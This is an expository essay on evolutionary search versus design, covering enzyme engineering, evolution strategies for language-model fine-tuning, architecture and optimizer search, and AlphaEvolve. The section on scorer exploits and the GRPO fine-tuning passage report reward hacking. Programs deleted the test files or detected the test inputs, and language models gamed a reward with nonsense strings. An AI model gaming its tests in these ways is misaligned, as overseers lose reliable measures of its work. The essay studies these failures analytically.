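Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Each is a chain of amino acids whose sequence determines how the chain folds and what it does. In the 1980s, chemists wanted enzymes that would work in factories, but did not understand this relationship well enough to design them. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer, used evolution instead, and shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

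One of her first successes was with subtilisin E, a bacterial enzyme that cuts up other proteins. It works in water but loses most of its activity in dimethylformamide, a solvent useful to chemists. In *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, Chen and Arnold (1993) set out to restore that activity. They copied the enzyme's gene by a method that deliberately introduced scattered errors, then put the copies into bacteria. Each bacterium grew into a colony that made its own version of the enzyme. They transferred the enzymes to plates containing milk protein and the solvent, where a working enzyme digests the protein and leaves a visible ring. The colony with the largest ring supplied the gene for the next round.

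Subtilisin E has 275 amino acids, which allows 5,225 single changes and about 13.6 million pairs of changes. Chen and Arnold examined about 4,000 colonies in three rounds. With so few colonies, each round could find only one or two helpful changes, so the test had to detect small gains. *Innovation by Evolution* (Arnold, 2018) describes a typical good mutation as one that only doubles an enzyme's activity. Large improvements come from multiplying such gains over several generations.

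The search also needed a first step that was not too difficult. The natural enzyme was too weak to test in more than 20% to 30% solvent. Arnold's group had therefore begun with a lower concentration of solvent, found four useful changes separately, and combined them by hand. The resulting enzyme was strong enough to test on plates with 35% solvent, where the three rounds started. This gradual increase in difficulty served the same purpose as the rewards for simpler operations in Lenski's Avida experiment.

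The table shows each version's catalytic efficiency in thousands of litres per mole per second. Catalytic efficiency measures how fast an enzyme works when the substance it acts on is scarce.

| Version of the enzyme | In water | In 20% solvent | In 40% solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 38 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Three changes combined | 360 | 44 | 6.8 |
| Four changes combined | 249 | 32 | 7.5 |
| Ten changes, after three rounds | 274 | 99 | 21 |

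In 60% solvent, and with a slightly different test molecule, the final enzyme was 256 times as efficient as the natural one. Arnold says it worked as well there as the natural enzyme does without solvent. But the three rounds produced only a small part of the improvement. In 40% solvent, the four changes the group had combined by hand made the enzyme 47 times as efficient, and the three rounds multiplied this by 2.8.

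Combining changes by hand was risky. The fourth change almost tripled the natural enzyme's efficiency in 20% solvent, but when the group added it to the other three, efficiency fell from 44 to 32. Chen and Arnold therefore preferred to work in rounds, so that each new change has to help in the presence of all the earlier ones. The disadvantage is that the search follows a single path, which may lead to a dead end. In this case the search was able to continue. *Directed evolution of subtilisin E in Bacillus subtilis to enhance total activity*, by You and Arnold, reports two more rounds, which added three more amino acid changes.

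Arnold could not have planned the changes, and even afterwards could not explain how they improved the enzyme. The method clearly succeeded without that understanding, but natural evolution had already produced most of the solution. It supplied the starting enzyme, and seven of the ten changes also occur in related natural enzymes, though no natural enzyme has more than three of them.

Directed evolution depends on such a starting point. Most amino acid sequences do nothing useful, and a search that makes one or two changes at a time cannot cross large regions of useless ones. In Arnold's words, it "can innovate when the innovation is already present". To obtain enzymes for reactions unknown in biology, her group began with chemical reasoning. Two members noticed that certain natural enzymes, while working, take a highly reactive form that resembles a reagent chemists use to attach carbon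 atoms. They gave these enzymes a synthetic ingredient, found that the new reaction took place, and used directed evolution to improve it. One result was an efficient enzyme for making an ingredient of an antidepressant.

### Designing enzymes by computer

To design an enzyme from scratch, chemists first work out which amino acids, and in what arrangement, could hold the reacting molecules at the most difficult point of the reaction. They then look for a protein that will keep those amino acids in place.

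Early computer-designed enzymes were poor catalysts. A standard test is the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction in which the enzyme removes a proton from a ring-shaped molecule. *Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein* reports that earlier designs for this reaction had efficiencies between 0 and 200 M⁻¹ s⁻¹ before researchers redesigned or evolved them. For the retro-aldol reaction, designers planned several interactions, but only one amino acid contributed much. Directed evolution later replaced the planned arrangement with a group of four amino acids that nobody had designed.

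The designs of 2025 were far better. In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues assembled new enzymes from fragments of natural proteins, with no rounds of laboratory improvement. An earlier version of their paper, *High-efficiency Kemp eliminases by complete computational design*, reports an efficiency of 12,700 for the best one, which has more than 140 differences from any natural protein. Kamerlin (2025), in *Harnessing Conformational Dynamics and Computational Design to Generate Novel Enzymes*, reports about 20,000 for another Kemp enzyme, after computer-guided changes and very few laboratory tests.

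Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison with evolution in *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*. They designed enzymes for the Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction, which joins two carbon compounds and which no known natural enzyme performs efficiently. Other groups had already designed a weak enzyme for this reaction and improved it by directed evolution. The speeds are the maximum number of molecules that one enzyme molecule can convert per minute.

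| Enzyme | How researchers obtained it | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| BH32 | Earlier computational design | 0.0022 |
| BH32.8 | Eight rounds of evolution from BH32, with 13,590 clones tested | 0.0168 |
| MBH48 | New computational design, one of 45 tested | 0.025 |
| BH1.8 23H | Further evolution from BH32.8, with one amino acid changed back | 1.13 |

So 45 designs produced a faster enzyme than eight rounds of evolution, and required about 1/300 as many laboratory tests. But the best evolved enzyme with the same key amino acid was still 45 times faster than the new design, MBH48. Braun and colleagues also built MBH48 around an arrangement of active amino acids copied from BH1.8, itself a product of directed evolution.

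Of the researchers' 35 retro-aldol enzyme designs, 32 worked, but the fastest was more than a hundred times slower than the evolved enzyme that had supplied the active amino acids. Two designs reproduced the arrangement of those amino acids with near-atomic accuracy but were over 100,000 times slower than the evolved enzyme. The researchers' predictions of which designs would be best barely correlated with the measured results. Computational design therefore still involves making and testing dozens of candidates, although researchers don't breed new candidates from the best ones.

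Braun and colleagues relied on neural networks, such as AlphaFold, that had learned from the sequences and structures of known proteins, so their method isn't purely human design either. Training by gradient descent had extracted some of the information that natural selection had accumulated in those proteins, and people decided how to use it.

The 2026 review *Protein engineering* finds that, across the field, computation can now match the early rounds of directed evolution, but that the resulting enzymes are generally less active than natural enzymes and those evolved extensively in the lab. *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis*, another 2026 review, adds that design works best for reactions already studied in detail, often through directed evolution. The results for Kemp enzymes may therefore overstate what designers can do with an unfamiliar reaction.

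Computational design is currently the better method when chemists understand the reaction and need a new protein that works at all. Once they have a working enzyme and want the fastest version, directed evolution is better. For an unfamiliar reaction, a chemist will often do best to look for a natural protein with a trace of the right activity and evolve it.

Many laboratories now use both evolution and design. Arnold co-authored *Sequence-based generative AI design of versatile tryptophan synthases* (Lambert, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026), which uses AI to write new enzyme sequences. Her group also contributed to *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which combines newly designed proteins with directed evolution to make ring-shaped molecules common in drugs.

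### When designers can improve on evolution

Bostrom and Sandberg give three reasons why a designer might improve on the human body, and they help to explain this pattern. Conditions may have changed since the body evolved (changed trade-offs), the designer may want something other than what natural selection favours (a difference in values), and some improvements may have been beyond the reach of natural selection (evolutionary restrictions).

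All three apply to natural enzymes. Subtilisin E evolved in water, so it could be improved for use in solvent. It evolved to help a bacterium live rather than to cut up a laboratory's test molecule, which may be why the engineered versions were seven to nine times as efficient even in water. No bacterium could evolve to use a synthetic ingredient it never encountered.

Directed evolution removes the first two reasons, because the experimenter chooses both the conditions and the goal. Like any search by small steps, it still needs a working start and can get stuck at a local optimum. Designers now have an advantage here because they can build a protein more than 140 changes away from any natural one in a single step. They have much less advantage in fine adjustment, where small steps can keep improving the protein and it is hard to tell why each one helps.

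The other two cases also fit. Thompson's circuit failed in the cold because the trade-off had changed. It had evolved in a warmer room, and the score did not penalize it for depending on that temperature. NASA's change of orbit made a good antenna useless, but the engineers could respond quickly because they understood that symmetry was the problem. They fixed that part by reasoning and left the bends in the wire to the search.

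### Passing the test and missing the purpose

A fitness function can also fail to capture what the experimenter values. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of this from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Many describe scorer exploits, in which a candidate gets a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

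In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. He scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or a snake-like motion. The search produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Sometimes the score leaves out a requirement so obvious that no expert would mention it. One search designed a lens system that performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study, but one of the lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The NASA team had a mild form of this problem when their first search favored branching wires that were difficult to make.

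In other cases, the simulator is wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions applied forces that a human engineer would have had no reason to try. The forces were too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, which the scorer treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

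A program under test may even be able to change the test. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one experiment, it scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every program received full marks. In another experiment, GenProg made a sorting program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. Programs evolved with language models have exploited their tests in similar ways.

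When researchers close one loophole in an evolutionary search, another often remains. Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognised the inputs used in the test and stopped copying there. When Ofria made the inputs random, organisms evolved that performed the speed-increasing tasks only some of the time, so many passed the test by chance. He succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

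We can't estimate from these stories how often evolutionary search goes wrong, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions. But they believe the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. Most of the researchers found a remedy once they understood how the winning design got its score. Finding one is harder when the design is as obscure as Thompson's circuit.

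## Neural networks with evolved weights, architectures and learning rules

Thompson's search had 1,800 bits to set, and Arnold's enzyme had 275 amino acids. A large neural network can have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent already sets these weights well, so evolutionary search has to compete with a better method here than it did in antenna design. Researchers have also tried to evolve a network's architecture (its layers and how they connect) and its learning rule (the procedure that changes the weights during training), both of which people usually choose.

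### Estimating a slope from random trials

Most attempts to evolve the weights of large networks use evolution strategies. These methods test random changes to a model's weights, then move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the direction of the move as

g = (1/(nσ)) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

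Here θ is the list of the model's current weights, F is the fitness function and n is the number of trials. For trial i, the computer draws εᵢ, a list with one random number for each weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies these numbers by σ, which sets the size of the changes, and adds the products to the weights. The formula's result, g, estimates how steeply fitness rises with each weight. The computer then adds a small multiple of g to θ and repeats the process.

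Suppose a model has one weight, θ, currently at 0, and its score is 10 + 3θ. With σ = 0.1, draws of +1 and −1 produce scores of 10.3 and 9.7. The formula gives (10.3 − 9.7)/(2 × 0.1) = 3, which is the true slope.

As the number of weights grows, each trial provides less information about any one of them. Suppose a network has three weights, and the true slopes of the score with respect to them are 2, −1 and 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, each trial moves every weight up or down by exactly σ, and we measure only the change in score.

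| Direction of the three changes | Change in score, divided by σ | Slopes estimated from this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up | 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Up, up, down | −3 | −3, −3, 3 |
| Up, down, up | 7 | 7, −7, 7 |
| Up, down, down | −1 | −1, 1, 1 |
| Average of the four | | 2, −1, 4 |

The average of the trials is exactly right, even though each trial is wrong on its own. The second trial would push the first weight the wrong way, because the change to the third weight lowered the score. Each trial returns only one number, which doesn't show which weights raised or lowered the score.

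Gradient descent gets all three slopes from one trial. It uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error to find each weight's contribution. Running the network and then backpropagating takes about three times as much computation as only running the network, however many weights there are.

The gap grows with network size. If the score rises linearly with the weights and the search first subtracts the average score, the squared noise in the gradient estimate g is (d + 1)/n times the squared signal, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of trials. A network with a million weights therefore needs about a million trials before the signal is as large as the noise. OpenAI's web article *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) reports that evolution strategies could be as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation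 at learning to recognise handwritten digits.

This formula can overestimate the number of trials needed. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a simple model two copies of every input doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. The number of trials depends on how many independent directions of change affect the score, and there may be far fewer of these than there are weights.

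### Where evolution strategies help

Backpropagation cannot calculate a slope through the rules of a game, which a program either wins or loses. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, avoids this problem by making the model choose its actions partly at random. It then uses backpropagation to make the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. The resulting estimate of the slope is noisy, as it is with evolution strategies, so evolution strategies have a chance to compete.

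Evolution strategies have the best chance of competing with reinforcement learning when rewards arrive late. If a reward comes only after a thousand actions, reinforcement learning cannot easily identify which of them produced it, and the variance of its estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies change the weights once, before the game begins, so the length of the game adds no noise. Reinforcement learning can reduce its noise by giving less credit to actions taken long before the reward, but this biases the estimate if those actions mattered.

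Evolution strategies also suit large numbers of cheap computers. If every machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their changes, so each machine only has to send out its score. Machines that share gradients have to send a number for every weight.

Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. They also compared the method with A3C, then a leading reinforcement learning method, on 51 Atari video games. Evolution strategies did better on 23 and worse on 28. They needed about three times as many frames of play as A3C but a similar amount of computation, since they did not use backpropagation.

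The evolutionary search failed completely on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to fetch a key before scoring anything. According to OpenAI, a network with random weights is very unlikely to reach the key, whereas random actions occasionally reach it. As with the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU, the search had no partial progress to build on.

The same article states that evolution strategies have "very little to do with biological evolution". All the trials contribute to one central model, so no lineages compete. Evolution strategies still count as evolutionary search in the broad sense, because each round builds on the changes that scored well, but they are close to gradient descent with a noisy estimate of the gradient.

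### Fine-tuning language models

For several years, researchers generally assumed that this noise made evolution strategies useless for models with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested the assumption on seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The models had already been trained on text by gradient descent, and the researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on Countdown, a task in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

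Each round of evolution strategies tested only 30 altered copies of the model. Accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for the same number of training trials with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies but only to 0.5% with GRPO.

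Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited the scorer with short strings of nonsense symbols, unless the researchers penalised them for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies did not do this in their runs, even without the penalty. They suggest that evolution strategies optimise the average reward across many similar models, so an exploit that works only at one exact setting of the weights will score badly. This is plausible, but they tested it on one model and one simple reward.

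A replication did not reproduce the large advantage on Countdown. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues applied the evolutionary method from Qiu's team to two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown but got very different results for GRPO. Qiu's team ran GRPO with two settings, and the table gives the better score for each model.

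| Countdown accuracy | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights: Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights: Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights: Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights: Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

With both models, GRPO scored far higher in the second experiment, so the first comparison probably underestimated it. Abdi and colleagues describe the gap between the methods as three to four points, which fits most of their results, but the gap was 22 points with Llama on Countdown.

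They also found that evolution strategies damaged earlier abilities. One model had nearly stopped improving at Countdown after 200 rounds, but its accuracy on a test of common sense kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, that accuracy stayed stable. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that this movement causes forgetting. Their evolved models moved 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models but generally kept their other abilities. When they undid the many small changes and kept only the larger ones, most of the improvement remained. They blame the earlier result on overfitting, because Abdi's team used only 200 training examples and tested forgetting on one model and one task.

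We would expect this movement from the noise formula. With 30 trials and a billion weights, less than 0.02% of each step would lie along the true slope, and the rest would be random drift. The method can still work if drift in most directions hardly affects the score.

Ba and colleagues also compared the two methods using equal amounts of computation and found that they improve different things. The table shows average scores when a model has one attempt at each question and when it has 32 attempts and needs only one correct answer.

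| Model and attempts | Before | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion weights, 1 attempt | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| The same, 32 attempts | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights, 1 attempt | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| The same, 32 attempts | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion weights, 1 attempt | 47.7% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| The same, 32 attempts | 77.4% | 78.0% | 78.9% |

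GRPO improves the first answer but tends to make all the answers alike. Evolution strategies improve the first answer less, and made it slightly worse in the larger Qwen model, but they preserve more variety. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, report the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion weights, where evolution strategies usually catch up when each model gets two attempts. Several of them had worked on the original Countdown study, and for their largest models they used other teams' published reinforcement-learning models as the comparison. Variety is useful in mathematics or programming, where a checker can pick out the correct answer, but much less useful when a user sees only the first reply.

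### Larger populations and random guesses

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights would normally need 16.8 million random numbers for each trial. EGGROLL draws two lists of 4,096 numbers and multiplies them to fill the table, so a graphics processor (GPU) can test many altered models almost as fast as it runs one model on many inputs. For models with a billion weights, this made training about a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate under simplifying assumptions that the shortcut adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at this width. Their improved version of EGGROLL did better than the original in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion weights and never did significantly worse.

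Sarkar and colleagues mostly fine-tuned RWKV-7 models, which leave more memory free for testing variants than Transformers do, the architecture behind most language models. With the same hardware and time, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% on Countdown when fine-tuned by evolution and 23% with GRPO. Evolution also improved a 14-billion-weight model from 13% to 30% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and GRPO would not fit in memory at that size. The two methods performed about equally on ordinary Transformers.

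They also trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. It used only 8-bit integers, which are awkward for backpropagation, and each update drew on as many as 1,048,576 trials. The model needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, where fewer is better. A Transformer with the same number of layers, trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, needed 3.58. But training the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The Transformer was also trained with plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive methods developers normally use, so backpropagation could probably have done better.

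Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, raise a different doubt about the fine-tuning results. They made random changes to a trained model, kept the 50 best versions and combined their answers by voting. No version built on an earlier one, so there was no cumulative selection. With equal training computation, the method matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies in most tests on models of up to 8 billion weights. However, it takes 50 times as much computation to use, since all 50 models answer each question, and part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers.

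Gan and Isola explain that after a large model is trained on text, many nearby settings of its weights perform better, so almost any search will find one. The share of random changes that help increases with the size of the model, which may be why larger models need fewer trials. Ba and colleagues found that 16 trials per round did nearly as well as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, but not for one with 0.5 billion. Good solutions are so rare around an untrained network that a search has to approach them step by step. Fine-tuning by evolution therefore depends heavily on earlier training by gradient descent.

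### Evolving the architecture

Backpropagation adjusts a network's weights but does not directly determine whether to add a layer. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2019), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google used evolution to make architectural choices. They kept a population of 100 networks. In each round, the algorithm picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate one with a small change to its operations or connections, and trained the copy by gradient descent. The copy replaced the oldest network rather than the least accurate.

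Removing the oldest networks protects the search from lucky results. A network may score well once because its training happened to go well, but its design can survive for long only if its descendants also score well when trained from scratch.

The search trained 20,000 networks on small images, using 450 GPUs for about seven days, or nearly four GPU-hours per network. The researchers enlarged one of the winners, AmoebaNet-A, to 469 million weights. It set a record on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, by classifying 83.9% of the images correctly.

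Real's team compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, giving each the same amount of computation and the same set of possible networks. Evolution improved faster than reinforcement learning at first and found smaller networks, but the two ended with about the same accuracy. Both were slightly more accurate than random search. In *Neural Architecture Search: A Survey* (2019), Elsken, Metzen and Hutter report error rates on small images of roughly 4% for random search and 3.5% for evolution and reinforcement learning.

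Random search did so well because people had already done much of the design. The set of possible networks came from earlier work at Google, in which researchers had fixed the overall plan as a stack of repeated modules and chosen a short list of operations known to work on images. The search only had to arrange the operations inside two kinds of module. A sample of 300 random designs has a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 1%. When people have already excluded most of the bad designs, the best 1% may be almost as good as the very best.

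Other researchers also found that random search could match more elaborate methods. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, combined random search with weight sharing between candidate networks. They got the best result of any architecture search on a standard language test and a competitive one on images. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, found that leading search methods did no better on average than choosing an architecture at random from the same set.

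AmoebaNet's record therefore depended a good deal on the set of options humans had designed, the gradient descent that trained every candidate, and the enlargement of the network at the end. Evolution did modestly better than random choice and used 3,150 GPU-days.

### Evolving the learning rule

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of this human help. Each candidate was a program with three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from examples. All three started empty, and mutations inserted, deleted or altered instructions in them. The available instructions were basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They included no ready-made neural network layers and no command to calculate a gradient.

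Real and colleagues found that even for trivial tasks, as few as one program in 10^12 in such a space was acceptable. Inheritance is most valuable when good designs are too rare to find by chance, and evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks became harder, the opposite of what happened with architectures.

The search rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks that learned by a simple form of gradient descent, using backpropagation. The researchers then evolved programs to distinguish between pairs of image categories. The best program added noise to its inputs, normalised its gradients and averaged its weights over time, all techniques that people had developed separately. It classified 84.1% of the images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple two-layer network designed by hand and 77.7% for a linear model.

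This is strong evidence that evolution can find known machine learning ideas without being given them. But a two-layer network was a very weak baseline in 2020, when human-designed image networks were far more accurate. Real's team had also supplied the division into three parts, a list of operations suited to machine learning, and small tasks that took almost no time to score.

A later Google project used a similar method to search for a practical optimizer, the part of a learning rule that decides how far to move each weight once backpropagation has found the slopes. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Chen, Liang and colleagues started from the code of AdamW, the human-designed optimizer that most developers used, and evolved it. Starting from an empty program would have been harder, since the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. The search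 took about 3,000 days of computing on Google's specialised chips.

The result is called Lion. Leaving out a term that slowly shrinks the weights, its rule is

new weight = old weight − step size × sign(0.9m + 0.1 × slope)

Here m is a running average of earlier slopes, and the sign is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction varies. AdamW adjusts the size of each move and stores two running averages for every weight, whereas Lion stores one. The evolved code was longer. People removed instructions that had little effect and later worked out why the remaining ones might help.

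Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of some image models by up to 2% and cut the computation needed to train others by up to a factor of five. Google also used it to predict which search advertisements people would click. The gains on language models were smaller. In independent tests, reported in *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) found that Lion's advantage disappeared against a standard optimizer allowed to finish its normal training schedule.

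The most successful new optimizer since then, Muon, was designed by people. Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced it in 2024, after reasoning about how a whole table of weights should change at once. In 2025, Moonshot AI used a variant to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues confirmed that Muon was among the fastest optimizers, although its advantage over a carefully tuned AdamW shrank to about 10% for their largest models.

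Evolutionary work on optimizers continues, but much of it is not aimed at training neural networks. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use language models to rewrite the code of optimizers that learn from experience. These optimizers solve standard numerical test problems, so they are not direct successors to Lion.

### What leading models use

The companies with the strongest models publish few details of how they build them, so most of the evidence comes from open models. People designed the main components of those models, including the Transformer, backpropagation, AdamW, Muon and GRPO.

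The clearest evolved component is a small one, the activation function squared ReLU. An activation function is a simple operation that a network applies to the signals between its layers. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Primer*, So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) evolved variations on the Transformer and found that squaring ReLU's output was one of the two changes that helped most. Nvidia used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 language models, and the RWKV-7 models that Sarkar's team fine-tuned also use it.

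Many other language models use SwiGLU, which came partly from automated search and partly from human design. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found its Swish function in 2017 by exhaustive search and reinforcement learning, though people had already proposed nearly the same function. Noam Shazeer then combined Swish with an older human idea, tested the combination alongside several alternatives, and reported that it worked well. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". This was human design with little understanding, and it resembled a very small evolutionary search in which a person chose the variations.

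### Testing the "Bitter Lesson"

Writers who favour evolution often appeal to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that in seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. For example, chess programs that searched many moves ahead defeated programs built on chess expertise, and the pattern was similar in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

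Evolution can keep improving with more computation. Sarkar's small language model did so as the number of trials per update rose from two to over a million. But gradient descent also improves with more computation, and it gets far more out of each unit. Cheaper computing helps both methods, so it does not by itself close the 180-fold gap between them. Evolution could become more competitive where computing is plentiful and data are scarce, because it can keep using more computation on the same examples.

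Image recognition is Clune's example of learned systems replacing hand-made ones. After AmoebaNet, it continued to rely less on built-in human knowledge, as Sutton advocated, but researchers still trained the networks by gradient descent. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues used a Transformer with fewer built-in assumptions about images than AmoebaNet had. It reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, helped by training on 300 million additional images.

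Gradients can even discover learning rules. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used gradient descent over the experience of many learners to train a network that produces the targets from which other networks learn. The resulting rule did better on Atari games than the leading human-designed rules. Sutton's argument predicts this kind of success for any search that makes good use of computation.

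The results of evolutionary search fit Sutton's essay less well. AutoML-Zero built in the least human knowledge and produced programs that nobody needed. Lion, which evolved from the best human design available, ended up in a commercial product. Sutton could reply that human knowledge always helps in the short run, and that his lesson is about what happens once computing is much cheaper. He may turn out to be right about learning rules. But for researchers with a fixed budget, evolution has so far worked better when it started from a good human design.

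## AlphaEvolve and programs evolved with language models

The searches that produced AutoML-Zero's programs and the Lion optimizer changed code at random, whereas in code evolution a language model writes the changes. The best-known such system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a mathematician wants to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. This is one of more than fifty mathematical problems on which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, tested the system. It works like this:

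1. The mathematician writes a starting program and a scorer, and marks the parts of the program that may change. The starting program can be very crude. The scorer checks that the circles fit, then returns the sum of their radii.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with instructions and any background the mathematician has supplied.
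4. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent's code and its replacement.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, then runs and scores the new program. Quick tests can remove faulty programs before the full test, which may take hours.
6. The new program and its score go into the archive, and the process returns to step 2.

The archive holds a variety of programs as well as the best one found so far. If one approach gets stuck at a local optimum, the search can continue from another.

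For many mathematical problems, the evolving program searches for an answer rather than stating one directly. It has a fixed time (1,000 seconds, for example) to improve on the best arrangement found so far. One slow, compute-intensive reply from the language model can therefore start a search through millions of arrangements, each needing little compute. The best programs early in the evolution tend to make large improvements to poor arrangements, while later ones make fine adjustments to good arrangements.

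### How a language model's changes differ from random ones

A random change to a program usually breaks it. A line of 30 characters drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard has about 10^59 possible versions, and hardly any of them would run. Earlier researchers reduced this problem by mutating whole operations instead of characters, but they had to choose suitable operations for each type of task.

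A language model is trained on a vast amount of human code, so its edits usually follow the rules of the programming language and resemble changes a programmer might try. Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. In a single reply, the model enlarges the network, adds a safeguard against overfitting, replaces the optimizer Adam with AdamW, and gives reasons for these changes.

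A language model has two of the advantages that Yudkowsky credited to programmers: it can change several interdependent parts at once and borrow methods from other fields. It also comes close to Turing's experimenter. This makes the search far more efficient but also much more dependent on human design, because the model learned which changes look promising from code that people wrote.

### FunSearch, the predecessor

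AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of their tests was the cap set problem, which is to find as many lists of n digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three lists form a line. Three lists form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of three in every position.

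The researchers wrote a skeleton program that builds a set one list at a time, always adding the highest-priority list that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the short function that assigns priorities, starting from one that treated all lists the same. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, with the better one last, and the language model wrote the next version. Several populations evolved separately on "islands". Every four hours, FunSearch cleared the worse half of the islands and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island.

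For lists of eight digits, FunSearch found a set of 512, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size, and the results required about a million samples from the language model.

People also contributed between runs. A constant whose exact value is unknown describes how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases. FunSearch first raised the proven lower bound on this constant from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated certain groups of positions alike. They restricted the next search to solutions with this symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the total improvement came after people narrowed the search.

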